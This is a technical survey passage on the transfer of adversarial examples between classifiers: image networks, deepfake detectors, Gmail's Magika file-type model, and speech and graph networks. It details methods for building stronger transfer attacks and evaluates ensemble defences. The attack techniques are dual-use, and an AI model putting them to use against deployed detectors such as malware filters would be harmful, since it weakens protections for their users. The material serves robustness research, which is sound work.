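Attacks on a separately trained copy of the target nearly always work, and attacks from another group mostly fail. BiT-101x3 and ResNet-164 are both convolutional, yet attacks transfer between them even less often than from the transformer to either. Across the three pure transformers, attacks fooled the BiT networks on 42.5% to 62.0% of images and the ResNets on only 13.0% to 19.9%. The BiT networks have convolution in common with the ResNets and pre-training data in common with the transformers. On this evidence, a network's training data matters at least as much as whether it uses convolution or attention.

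Transfer between architectures also depends on which network the attack is computed on. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.062 (about 16/255), attacks computed on ViT-L-16 fooled ResNet-50 on 43.7% of images, while attacks computed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L-16 on 18.8%. Between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, the rates in the two directions were 86.7% and 89.4%. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also found that attacks computed on transformers transfer better than those computed on convolutional networks, and linked this to transformers relying less on high-frequency detail.

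*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) used VMI-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer, and again found transformers harder to fool with attacks built on other kinds of networks. But the attacks that transferred best there were built on ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional networks with many design choices borrowed from transformers. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) describes an attack that ignores the gradients of the attention units and changes only some image patches at each step, which raised transfer even "across very wide architectural gaps between models". Attacking several networks at once improves transfer between architectures further.

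Low transfer between architectures does not make a transformer robust. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked each of the eight CIFAR-10 networks directly, using a PGD variant that adjusts its step size automatically, accuracy fell to 0.0% on all eight. An attacker who only guesses that the target is a transformer does nearly as well. Attacks computed on ViT-B-16 fooled ViT-L-16, which has twice as many layers, on 88.9% of images.

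Mahmood and colleagues also used the low transfer between groups to build a defense that pairs a ViT with a BiT network and chooses one at random for each input. On ImageNet, an attack computed on the ViT alone fools the ViT every time and the BiT network on 26.3% of images, so choosing at random should limit this attack to a success rate of about 63%. But their joint attack, which adds the two networks' gradients and weights the transformer's gradient by its attention, succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet and 74.0% on CIFAR-10. Low transfer between the two networks therefore gave little protection against an attacker who had the weights of both.

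The pair did better against outside attackers. One such attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images, labels from querying the system, and a pre-trained transformer as surrogate. The pair kept 57% accuracy against this attacker, 26.2 points more than a single model. Against an attack that used up to 10,000 queries per image, the gain was 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of that gain may come from the random choice itself, because an attacker who searches for the decision boundary with repeated queries gets answers from two different boundaries.

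### Separating architecture from training

Two published networks rarely differ in architecture alone. Their developers used different random seeds, learning rates, image augmentations and sometimes different data. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, tried to measure these influences on one scale. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar clean accuracy, between 79% and 83%, and left out any that had used extra data or learned from another network's outputs. For each pair A and B, they ran 50-step PGD at 8/255 on images that both networks classified correctly and scored the pair as

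similarity(A, B) = log( average of the transfer rates A→B and B→A, in percent )

A pair that shares every attack scores log 100, or about 4.61. To see what training alone does, they also trained two architectures, ResNet-50 and the small transformer ViT-S, many times over while changing one kind of thing. Undoing the logarithm turns the average scores back into approximate transfer rates:

| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
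|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (about 69%) | 4.21 (about 67%) |
| Learning rate, weight decay and similar settings | 4.05 (about 57%) | 4.22 (about 68%) |
| Training regime, such as augmentation or self-supervised learning | 3.27 (about 26%) | 3.44 (about 31%) |
| Architecture, across all 69 networks | 2.73 (about 15%) | 2.73 (about 15%) |

The percentages are a little lower than the true average rates, because averaging logarithms gives large values less weight, but their order is clear. About two thirds of attacks still work on a network trained from a new random seed, and under a third work after a change of training regime. About 15% work on networks of different architectures, but the 69 networks in that row also differ in their seeds and settings, and partly in their training regimes. For ResNet-50, changing the regime alone produces nearly two thirds of the fall from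 the top row to the bottom row on a logarithmic scale. Architecture therefore accounts for only part of the drop to 15%, and this comparison can't isolate that part.

To find out which parts of an architecture matter, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components and trained a model to predict the similarity between networks from differences in those components. They shuffled one component at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The basic type of network mattered most, whether convolutional, transformer, or a third design that mixes patches with simple fully connected layers. The image resolution and the stem, which is the layer that first turns pixels into features, mattered about as much as the normalisation layers, the activation functions or the presence of attention. Depthwise convolution, a form of convolution that needs less computation, made hardly any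 difference.

When the networks were grouped by similarity, the convolutional ConvNeXt-T fell in a group with transformers such as Swin-T. These networks have the same kind of stem, which reads the image in 4 × 4 blocks. A convolutional network can apparently share more weaknesses with a transformer than with an older convolutional network.

Part of the resolution effect may come from how Hwang and colleagues resized images. When two networks took images of different sizes, the researchers resized the attacked image to fit the target. Su and colleagues had found that resizing can sharply reduce transfer, so they cropped or padded images instead. Resizing blurs a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values, regardless of what the two networks have learned. An attacker who knows the target's input size can account for the resizing when computing the attack.

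Mahmood and colleagues came closer to varying architecture alone by testing transformers from one family, pre-trained in the same way. Attacks computed on ViT-L-16 fooled a separately trained copy of it on 89.6% of CIFAR-10 images and ViT-B-16, which has half the layers, on 78.4%. They fooled ViT-B-32, which uses 32-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones, on 55.6%, and a hybrid that combines attention with ResNet layers on 30.3%. In this family, changing how the network takes in the image reduced transfer much more than changing its depth. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where attacks on ViT-L-16 with 224-pixel-wide images succeeded on 90.9% of images against the smaller ViT-B-16 but on 64.5% against another ViT-L-16 that takes 512-pixel-wide images.

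Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025) isolated the effect of architecture most directly, in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, and found almost none. They split the CIFAR-10 training images among three, five or seven networks, trained each network on its own share, and averaged the outputs. In some systems every network had the same architecture, and in others each network's architecture was chosen at random. They attacked each system with Common Weakness, a strong transfer attack that uses several surrogates at once, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In a regression over all the systems, using diverse architectures was associated with 0.76 percentage points of extra accuracy under attack, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.204).

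This doesn't contradict the gap between transformers and convolutional networks. All the architectures were convolutional, so the experiment didn't vary the basic type of network, which Hwang and colleagues found to matter most. It also tested an outside attacker against a whole system, and an attack built on several surrogates isn't tied to the quirks of one design. These results suggest that architecture alone can lower an attack's success by anywhere from zero to about 60 points. The large drops come from changing the basic type of network or the way it reads the image, and swapping one convolutional design for another does little to protect a system.

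### Training settings and training data

In the same regression, independent tuning accounts for 34.5 points of extra accuracy under attack. Independent tuning means searching separately for each network's learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, momentum carries part of the previous step into the next one, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero.

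The 34.5 points combine the effect of tuning the networks separately with the effect of splitting the data. Each tuned network saw only a share of the training set, while each member of the ordinary ensembles used for comparison saw all of it. Separate tuning may therefore not be 45 times as effective as using different architectures. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, none of these choices mattered much, because the regression's baseline was already about 94%.

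Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, separated the two. They kept the architecture fixed as ResNet-18, trained it on CIFAR-10 and changed one setting at a time. Their transferred attack used ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings, and a budget of 8/255. They also ran a query attack with 500 queries per image. Lowering the learning rate alone had these effects on a single network:

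| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |

Lowering the learning rate, which is not part of the architecture, let a network that had failed against every transferred attack withstand about half of them. It also reduced clean accuracy by 11 points and made the network easier to fool with query-based attacks. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 11% to 21% and reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 56%.

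Zimmer and Karame explain this by the shape of the loss. A low learning rate lets training settle where the loss curves sharply with respect to the weights, and they argue that it then also curves sharply with respect to the input. This brings the decision boundary closer, which helps an attacker who can query the model, but it also makes the model's gradient less aligned with those of smoother surrogates. Their upper bound on transfer, which resembles the one in *TRS*, doesn't support all of this argument, because it rises with the target's curvature when everything else is fixed. If the explanation is right, the reduction in transfer has to come from lower gradient alignment, and they did find that alignment fell with the learning rate.

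The protection therefore depends on which surrogates the attacker uses. All ten had default settings, so the low learning rate made the target unlike them. An attacker who guessed that the target had a low learning rate could train surrogates the same way and might recover much of the lost transfer.

Splitting the training data among networks has a large effect even without tuning. Zimmer and Karame trained seven ResNet-18 networks at the default learning rate and averaged their outputs. When all seven were trained on the whole training set, accuracy under transferred attack was 0%. When each was trained on its own seventh, it was 63%, and clean accuracy fell from 96% to 86%. Splitting the data among three networks gave only 7% accuracy under attack. Much of the gain that Andreina and colleagues attributed to tuning therefore probably comes from training each network on different images.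 This also fits the first experiment on transfer, in which Szegedy and colleagues found that far fewer attacks carried over to a network trained on the other half of MNIST.

### Capacity and adversarial training

A network's capacity, the range of functions it can represent, grows with its width and depth. Mądry and colleagues reported that as capacity grows, attacks transfer less well and the gradients of surrogate and target become less correlated. Klause and Bunzel found instead that larger ordinary networks were easier to fool with transferred attacks. Su and colleagues found that a network's family mattered more than its size, and that networks within a family behaved alike even at very different sizes. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, needed the largest changes to fool it, while a MobileNet with about 1.5 million was among the easiest to fool.

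The results of Mahmood and colleagues suggest that width and depth may affect transfer differently. Attacks transferred between ResNet-56 and ResNet-164 on 83.6% to 87.2% of CIFAR-10 images, so nearly tripling the depth made no visible difference. BiT-101x3 is twice as deep as BiT-50x1 and three times as wide. Attacks from the smaller network fooled the larger one on 51.4% of images, and attacks in the other direction succeeded on 75.9%. On ImageNet, the rates between BiT-50x1 and a network four times as wide were 24.9% and 28.0%, lower than from ViT-L-16 to either ResNet. This resembles what Mądry and colleagues saw, though the networks in each BiT pair also differ in depth. Width doesn't help against an attacker who copies it, since attacks from a separately trained BiT-101x3 fooled the original every time.

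Adversarial training reduces transfer much more reliably than any of these architectural choices. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that even advanced black-box attacks have limited success against simple adversarially trained models.

The comparison isn't quite fair to architecture, because adversarial training takes more computation and the result depends on the surrogate. In the tests by Mądry and colleagues, an adversarially trained surrogate did far more damage than an ordinary one. But adversarial training protects against attackers who don't rely on transfer. In the tests by Zimmer and Karame, an adversarially trained network had 86% accuracy on clean images, 69% under transferred attack and 68% under query attack. Their best-tuned ordinary network had 87% on clean images, 51% under transferred attack and 30% under query attack.

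### Deepfake and malware detectors

Unlike photograph classifiers, which must recognize hundreds of things, deepfake detectors only have to tell real faces from forged ones, so different designs may rely on the same faint traces of forgery. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos. Some work on pixels, while others look for irregularities in an image's frequencies. Four-step PGD with a budget of 9/255 succeeded on 99.6% of images against the detector it was computed on and on 89.8% against the other four. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the success rate by about ten points, and part of that drop would have occurred between networks of the same architecture trained from different random seeds.

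Weaker attacks lost more. FGSM fell from 71.7% to 56.5%, and an attack that changes both pixels and frequencies fell from 85.8% to 59.9%.

Serrano and colleagues also tested images from a second collection, Celeb-DF-V2. PGD succeeded on 65.1% of these when surrogate and target had the same architecture and on 66.7% when they did not. These results are weak evidence that changing the data protects a detector but changing the architecture doesn't, because all the surrogates and targets had trained on FaceForensics++. Only the test images changed, not what the attacker's model had learned. The detectors were also much less accurate on Celeb-DF-V2 before any attack, and the success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the attack didn't cause. FGSM's 49% on these images is about the error rate of random guessing.

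The detectors gained more from adversarial training. Averaged over the three attacks, 68.7% of transfers between different detectors succeeded. The rate fell to 34.2% when Serrano and colleagues trained each detector on PGD examples computed on itself, and to 14.4% when they used PGD examples computed on several detectors. Neither kind of training helped much on the second collection, where the rate stayed between 54% and 60%.

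In some real systems, the attacker doesn't need a good surrogate because the deployed model is public. Gmail uses a small convolutional network called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and choose a malware scanner for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) showed that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, which sends the file to the wrong scanner. Google had published Magika as open source and Gmail ran the same weights, so anyone could run a white-box attack on their own computer and email the resulting file, and no architecture could have prevented that.

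Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence that works when the defender keeps a small set of secrets about the model. Against their defence, which Google has put into Gmail, an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The number of bytes measures the attacker's effort, not how visible the change is. A file with a thousand altered bytes is still malware if it still runs, and it doesn't have to look unchanged to a person. A limit of 13 or 50 bytes therefore isn't a perturbation budget in the sense that 8/255 is for a picture.

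### Speech and graphs

Attacks on one speech recogniser often fail on another, which challenges the claim that attacks carry across architectures. One reason is that systems represent sound differently. Many recognisers turn a recording into a table of energies in different frequency bands before a network processes it. If two systems do this conversion differently, their networks can receive quite different inputs from the same altered recording. Two patch sizes in a vision transformer differ in a similar but less drastic way.

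Attackers on speech systems also tend to try to produce a particular sentence. This is a targeted attack with far more possible outputs than ImageNet's thousand labels, and target labels hardly transferred even between the ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues tested. So poor transfer of chosen sentences doesn't show that a recogniser would resist an attack that only tries to garble the transcript.

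Graph neural networks point the other way. They work on data such as a set of scientific papers that cite one another, where each paper is a node with its own list of features. Each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the best attack on the features in a simplified case. If one ignores the non-linear steps between the layers, a change ΔX to the table of features, with one row per node, changes the output of a network with L layers by

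Âᴸ · ΔX · W

Here Â records which nodes are connected, scaled by how many connections each has, and W is the product of all the layers' weights. With a limit γ on the sum of the squared changes, the change with the largest effect is

ΔX = √γ · u · w₁ᵀ

The vector u gives the size of the change to each node, and w₁ gives the direction in which its features change. Each entry of u is proportional to the square root of one plus the node's number of connections, so a node with eight neighbours gets a change 1.5 times as large as a node with three. Since u depends only on the graph, it is the same for every network that works on that graph. The direction w₁ is the combination of features that W amplifies most, so it depends only on the weights.

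On graphs whose features are continuous numbers, an attack that needs no gradients, computed for a standard graph convolutional network, kept 97% to 104% of its strength on four other architectures, including one that uses attention between neighbours. At 104%, the attack did slightly more damage to the other network than to the one it was computed for.

Mafi and colleagues add that the attack transfers only as far as the networks share the direction w₁, so a shared graph isn't enough by itself. When they replaced either u or w₁ with a random vector, the damage on graphs with continuous features fell by a factor of four to five. Near-complete transfer therefore suggests that five architectures trained on the same data learned to depend on nearly the same combination of features. A defender who swapped one way of mixing neighbours for another would leave both parts of the attack almost intact.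 To weaken it, the defender would have to change w₁ by training on different data or adding something to the training that discourages the usual direction.

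## Attacking from a multi-track network or from several networks at once

Most surrogates in these experiments were ordinary classifiers trained for accuracy. An attacker can do better by redesigning or retraining the surrogate, changing how the attack uses its gradients, or attacking several surrogates at once. A defence that withstands attacks from ordinary networks may fail against these stronger attacks.

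### The multi-track architecture

Fan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Model Architecture*, designed the multi-track architecture for attack rather than defence. They intended it as a surrogate network whose attacks would transfer better than those computed on ordinary networks.

Their argument starts from the chain rule, which writes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as a product with one factor per layer:

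∇ₓL = (∂L/∂Oₙ) · (∂Oₙ/∂Oₙ₋₁) · … · (∂O₁/∂x)

Here Oᵢ is the output of layer i, and n is the number of layers. If every factor in the surrogate matched its counterpart in the target, a transferred attack would work as well as a white-box one. Fan and colleagues assume that the early layers of different networks learn similar simple features, while the late layers learn network-specific ones. The mismatch between the two gradients would then come mostly from the late layers, and attacks from a surrogate with fewer late layers would transfer better. But a network with too few late layers classifies badly, and they argue that it won't learn the usual early features either.

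They didn't compare gradients to test the assumption about layers, and the assumption isn't always true. In Wiedeman and Wang's MNIST experiments, the late-layer values of one network were almost a linear function of another's.

An attacker can't know in advance how many late layers to keep, and training a separate surrogate of each size would be slow, so the multi-track architecture trains several sizes together. It is a grid of residual blocks, the standard building block of ResNet18, in short parallel tracks. Each track ends in its own output, or head, and also receives the features that earlier tracks computed, so the first head depends on one short track and the last on all of them. The attacker can compute the attack on whichever head works best, or on all the heads combined. In the main tests the grid was three blocks by four, and computing an attack on it took about as long as on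 an ordinary surrogate.

Fan and colleagues trained this network and three ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, then attacked the ordinary networks with a budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The iterated version of FGSM, with ten steps and fixed training settings, had these success rates:

| Target | Multi-track surrogate | Best ordinary surrogate | Worst ordinary surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 78.50% | 70.58% (ResNet18) | 41.71% (MobileNet) |
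| MobileNet | 56.12% | 52.80% (ResNet18) | 39.16% (GoogleNet) |
| ResNet18 | 65.72% | 58.38% (GoogleNet) | 41.70% (MobileNet) |

The multi-track surrogate beat the best ordinary one by 7.9, 3.3 and 7.3 points. The paper's headline claim is an improvement of "up to 40%". The closest match in these results is the 36.8-point gap between the multi-track surrogate and MobileNet when the target is GoogleNet. However, an attacker who could choose a surrogate would have used ResNet18 instead of MobileNet, which would have given a success rate above 70% without the multi-track network.

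In Fan and colleagues' tuned results, the multi-track surrogate beat the best ordinary one by 9.2 points on GoogleNet, 14.4 on MobileNet and 5.4 on ResNet18. But they tuned the multi-track surrogate over 160 combinations of 16 grid sizes and ten training lengths, and each ordinary surrogate over only the ten training lengths. They also chose the best settings by success on the target, which an attacker without access to the target couldn't do. Tuning the training length alone let attacks from GoogleNet fool MobileNet 54.87% of the time instead of 39.16%, a much larger gain than the 3.3 points the multi-track design had added.

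The budget of 0.1 is about 26 brightness levels, over three times the 8/255 that most CIFAR-10 experiments use. Distortion that large may be enough by itself to fool a network on images only 32 pixels wide. The success rate also includes mistakes the target makes without an attack. When ResNet18 is the target, the multi-track surrogate has the advantage of using the same residual blocks. Comparing it with ResNet18 as a surrogate is fairer because both use those blocks, and in that comparison the gains were 7.9 and 3.3 points.

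A separate test of the heads fits the theory only partly. With four tracks, the ten-step attack succeeded 49.7% of the time when computed on the first head, 60.6% on the fourth and 62.6% on all the heads together. The first head has the fewest late layers, so its low success rate supports the warning against cutting too many of them. Making the grid deeper than three blocks also reduced transfer, as the theory predicts.

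Fan and colleagues never attacked the multi-track network itself, so their results give no evidence that this design protects a classifier.

### Getting more out of one surrogate

An attacker can also keep a standard network and change how the attack uses its gradients. In networks such as ResNet, a skip connection adds each block's input to its output, so that zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ), where fᵢ₊₁ is the block's own layers, or residual module. Each block then contributes a factor of 1 + ∂fᵢ₊₁/∂zᵢ to the gradient. The 1 comes from the skip connection and the other term from the residual module. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, replaced this factor with

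1 + γ · ∂fᵢ₊₁/∂zᵢ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, the part of the gradient that passes through three residual modules shrinks to an eighth, while the part that skips them all keeps its full size. The network's predictions don't change, and the attack takes no extra computation.

At 16/255 on ImageNet, this raised the success rate of PGD from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v3 from 36.0% to 65.5%. From ResNet-18, which has far fewer skip connections, the success rate rose only from 23.2% to 28.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better the more skip connections the surrogate has. The pattern is much weaker without the altered gradient. Plain PGD from ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 succeeded on 22.8%, 23.0% and 26.6% of images, so these architectures help an attacker mainly when the attack is designed to exploit them.

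Parallel paths can help an attacker too. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, applied the method to Inception-v3, whose blocks contain several paths of different lengths. They multiplied each path's gradient by γ once for every convolutional layer on it, which gave shorter paths more weight. This raised PGD's success rate against VGG-16 from 29.7% to 45.4%.

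*Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) creates many slightly different surrogates, called ghost networks, from one trained network. At each step of the attack, it either sets random activations throughout the network to zero or multiplies each skip connection by a random number close to 1. With ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 8/255, attacks from a single ghost network had an average success rate of 17.4%, compared with 29.4% from the original network. But using a different ghost network at each of the ten steps raised the rate to 39.4% without extra computation. The perturbation then has to work on a changing network, so it can't depend much on the details of any one version.

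*Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows the same idea with an attack called CORTA, which searches for a perturbation that would still work if the surrogate were somewhat different. CORTA penalises perturbations that make the surrogate's output very sensitive to its exact weights, and it randomly mixes the activations of the attacked image with those of the clean one. With a single surrogate, it beat earlier attacks, including some that use several. The abstract gives a gain of 19.1 points over the best earlier method, but according to Microsoft's page on the paper, that figure comes from one case, an attack computed on ResNet-18 against the transformer Swin-B on CIFAR-100. As with the multi-track surrogate, an attacker can't use this figure to predict the gain on a typical target.

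### Retraining the surrogate

Changing the surrogate's weights can improve transfer more than changing its architecture. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with copies adversarially trained against very small perturbations. The training budget was 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm, over 200 times smaller than the largest ℓ2 change allowed by their attack's ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They computed targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often other networks gave the attacker's label. With the slightly robust surrogate instead of the ordinary one, the rate rose from 40.0% to 78.8% against VGG-16, from 3.9% to 33.4% against a vision transformer, and from 0.4% to 11.2% against CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

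Making the surrogate more robust doesn't always make its attacks transfer better. When Springer and colleagues raised the training budget to 1, success against VGG-16 fell back to 62.4%, while success against CLIP rose to 26.7%. They suggest that a very robust surrogate doesn't use many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so attacks on it don't alter those features. A slightly robust surrogate still uses many of them. In their tests, its features overlapped with those of every ordinary network, although no ordinary network overlapped substantially with all the others. If this is right, two ordinary networks of different designs may resist each other's attacks but both be vulnerable to attacks from a slightly robust one.

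Some training methods make a network a worse surrogate. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), attacks from a standard surrogate at 4/255 fooled a ResNet-50 on 54.3% of images. The rate fell to 34.7% when the surrogate was trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and to 18.5% at a stronger setting. Many published networks are trained with augmentations like this, which may explain part of the low transfer between them.

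Stopping a surrogate's training early can help the attacker. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that attacks made on partly trained surrogates transferred better than earlier methods. It also reports that a surrogate with the target's own architecture and training isn't the worst case for the defender, although researchers had assumed it was. Testing a defence against attacks made on a copy of itself, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, is therefore necessary but not enough.

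The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares many of these methods on the same 1,000 images at 16/255. The table gives success rates against two vision transformers (ViT and PiT), an adversarially trained network, and all 13 targets on average:

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack on ResNet-50 | 14.5% | 22.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| Ghost networks from ResNet-50 | 18.2% | 29.3% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
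| Skip-connection gradients on ResNet-50 | 18.9% | 33.5% | 41.3% | 46.5% |
| Four convolutional surrogates at once | 32.2% | 52.6% | 43.4% | 66.8% |
| ResNet-50 retrained to follow the data | 75.3% | 77.7% | 70.8% | 86.4% |

The averages overstate how well every attack transfers because the 13 targets include the surrogates. On the other networks, the attack in the last row had by far the largest effect. Its developers retrained ResNet-50 so that its gradient follows the direction in which an image becomes less typical of its class. An attack along this gradient makes the image less like the training examples of its class, which harms any classifier trained on similar data. The surrogate was still a convolutional ResNet-50, yet its attacks fooled the transformers over three quarters of the time. The difference between these designs therefore gives much less protection than the earlier tests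 with ordinary surrogates suggested.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues introduced attacks on an ensemble of surrogates in 2016. They averaged the probabilities that several networks assigned to each label and computed the perturbation from that average. Targeted examples made with a single surrogate almost never transferred with the chosen label, but a large proportion of those made with several surrogates did.

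The two linear classifiers from earlier show why this works. Suppose that each surrogate's gradient has norm 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the target's gradient and with every other surrogate's. A step along the average of K surrogate gradients has a cosine with the target's gradient of

0.3 · √K / √(1 + 0.3 · (K − 1))

The cosine similarity between the surrogates' averaged gradient and the target's gradient is 0.30 for one surrogate, 0.44 for four and just over 0.50 for twelve. With a budget of 1, a target with a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of norm 1 withstands the attack from one surrogate but not the attack from twelve. Averaging cancels the parts of the gradients specific to each surrogate and keeps the part they share.

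However many surrogates the attacker adds, the cosine never rises above √0.3, or about 0.55. If the target's gradient had a cosine of only 0.1 with each surrogate's, the limit would be about 0.18. A target that differs from all the surrogates therefore keeps some protection, but the attacker can remove it by adding a surrogate that resembles the target.

*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested attacks on seven targets, including transformers and newer convolutional networks, and found that the success rate rose in a regular way with the number of surrogates. With only a few surrogates, the result depended heavily on which ones the attacker picked.

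Choosing surrogates that differ from one another also helps against unusual targets. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combines a varied set of surrogates with a search for perturbations that still work after small changes. Its attack succeeded 75.7% of the time against ShuffleNetV2, a small convolutional network, and 30.4% of the time against AlexNet, compared with 38.2% and 18.9% for the best earlier attacks. But another attack, which randomly changes the image, did better against VGG-16, succeeding 93.3% of the time compared with 80.0%.

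Some reported success rates for ensemble attacks may be too optimistic. *TransferBench* (2025) examines methods that combine several surrogates with a few queries to the target. It argues that earlier tests neglected the choice of surrogates, rarely included robust targets, and didn't check whether the queries were necessary. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, adding three surrogates to ResNet-50 more than doubled success against the transformers but raised it by only 2.8 points against the adversarially trained network.

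### Whether more computation guarantees transfer

If adding surrogates keeps helping, an attacker with enough computing power might always be able to produce an attack that transfers. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) studies this possibility mathematically. It models attackers and defenders as circuits and measures their computing power by circuit size. The attacker sends a batch of inputs, and the defender labels them and may flag the batch as suspicious. An attack is transferable if every defender up to a certain size mislabels many of the inputs and flags the batch about as often as it would flag ordinary inputs.

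For classification, they prove that there is an attacker of size about S that can fool every defender much smaller than √S, a defender of size about S that can withstand every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. Size here measures computing power. The theorem requires that a circuit somewhat smaller than √S can learn the task. If S is a trillion, the weaker side has fewer than about a million units, ignoring constants.

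The proof sets up a zero-sum game between small attackers and small defenders. In such a game, one side has a mixed strategy that does well against every opponent, and a mixture of relatively few circuits does nearly as well. If the attackers have this strategy, the mixture is a transferable attack, which Gluch and colleagues describe as the theoretical counterpart of attacking an ensemble of surrogates. If the defenders have it, the defence publishes an ordinary classifier and uses the mixture to flag inputs, partly by checking whether the two disagree on the label.

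More computation therefore doesn't guarantee transfer even for classification, because the task may have a defence instead. The guarantee is also weak in practice. With one choice of constants, it ensures only that there is either an attack that causes errors on 21% of its inputs or a defence. Under that defence, each attack either causes errors on at most 54% of inputs or changes the flag rate by at least 0.1 points. For tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, two correct answers can differ, so a disagreement no longer indicates an error. Gluch and colleagues construct such a task that has neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic.

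In the theorem, the attacker can send any batch of inputs that looks natural as a whole, while attacks on image classifiers must stay within a small distance of a given image. The theorem doesn't predict transfer rates between image classifiers. But where a transferable attack in the theorem's sense exists, it works on every defender below the size limit, so no architecture within that limit would help.

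### Easy to attack from, hard to attack

An architecture that makes a good surrogate may or may not make a good target. Gradient alignment is symmetric, so if a surrogate's gradients align well with those of most other networks, attacks computed on those networks should also align well with the surrogate's gradient. By this reasoning, the multi-track network would be easier to fool with transferred attacks than an ordinary network, unless it also had a larger margin or smaller gradients. Nobody has tested this, and Fan and colleagues' experiments can't settle it.

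Other properties, such as the size of a network's margin relative to its gradients, affect how easy the network is to fool but not how useful it is as a surrogate. Slightly robust networks are therefore better surrogates than ordinary ones and also somewhat harder to fool directly. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, vision transformers were also better surrogates than convolutional networks but harder to fool with transferred attacks.

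A defence that relies on being built differently works only while the attacker's surrogates are built in the usual way. Wu and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 that had been trained on adversarial examples from several other networks to resist transferred attacks. PGD computed on ResNet-152 fooled it on 12.5% of images. The rate rose to 52.6% when they altered the skip-connection gradients and smoothed the gradient so that the attack depended less on exact pixel positions, and to 87.7% when they also used three surrogates instead of one. All three were ResNets or DenseNets, so the attacker needed neither a copy of the target's architecture nor any queries to the target.

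## Ensembles trained to fail on different inputs

Instead of relying on different architectures to reduce transfer between the networks in an ensemble, a defender can penalise them during training for sharing weaknesses. The aim is that an attack computed on one network won't fool the others, so the ensemble still gives the right answer. Several methods have done this since 2019, and some have cut transfer between members to almost nothing. But a short calculation shows that this gives little protection against an attacker who knows every member.

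### The budget needed to fool several members

Suppose each of an ensemble's N members is linear near some input. Let g₁ to g_N be the unit vectors along which the members' scores for the correct label fall fastest, and suppose these vectors are all at right angles to one another. A step of length ε along g₁ lowers the first member's score by ε and leaves the other scores unchanged, so no attack on a single member transfers.

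An attacker who knows all the members can add the directions together. The sum of N perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √N, so a step of length ε along the sum is

s = ε · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / √N

It lowers the score of member i by

s · gᵢ = ε / √N

because gᵢ is at right angles to every other term in the sum. If the attacker only has to fool k of the members, the step can leave out the rest, and each of the k scores falls by ε/√k. When all the members have the same margin, fooling k of them therefore takes a budget √k times as large as fooling one.

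Suppose three members vote, each has a margin of 0.5, and they share no attacks. A step of 0.5 flips one member, but the other two outvote it. A step of 0.71 flips two and makes the ensemble wrong, so the ensemble withstands a budget only 41% larger than a single member does. With nine voters, the budget is √5, or about 2.2, times a single member's, and reaching ten times would take 199 voters.

Most of the ensembles below average their members' probabilities instead of counting votes. If they averaged linear scores, the average would have the same margin and a gradient of norm 1/√N, so the factor would be √N, or 1.73 for three members.

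The members of a real ensemble start with partly aligned gradients. If the gradients of every pair have a cosine of c, fooling k members takes √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)) times the budget for fooling one. For two members, this factor is 1.24 at a cosine of 0.3 and 1.41 at a cosine of 0, so training that lowered the cosine from 0.3 to 0 would increase the attacker's required budget by only 14%.

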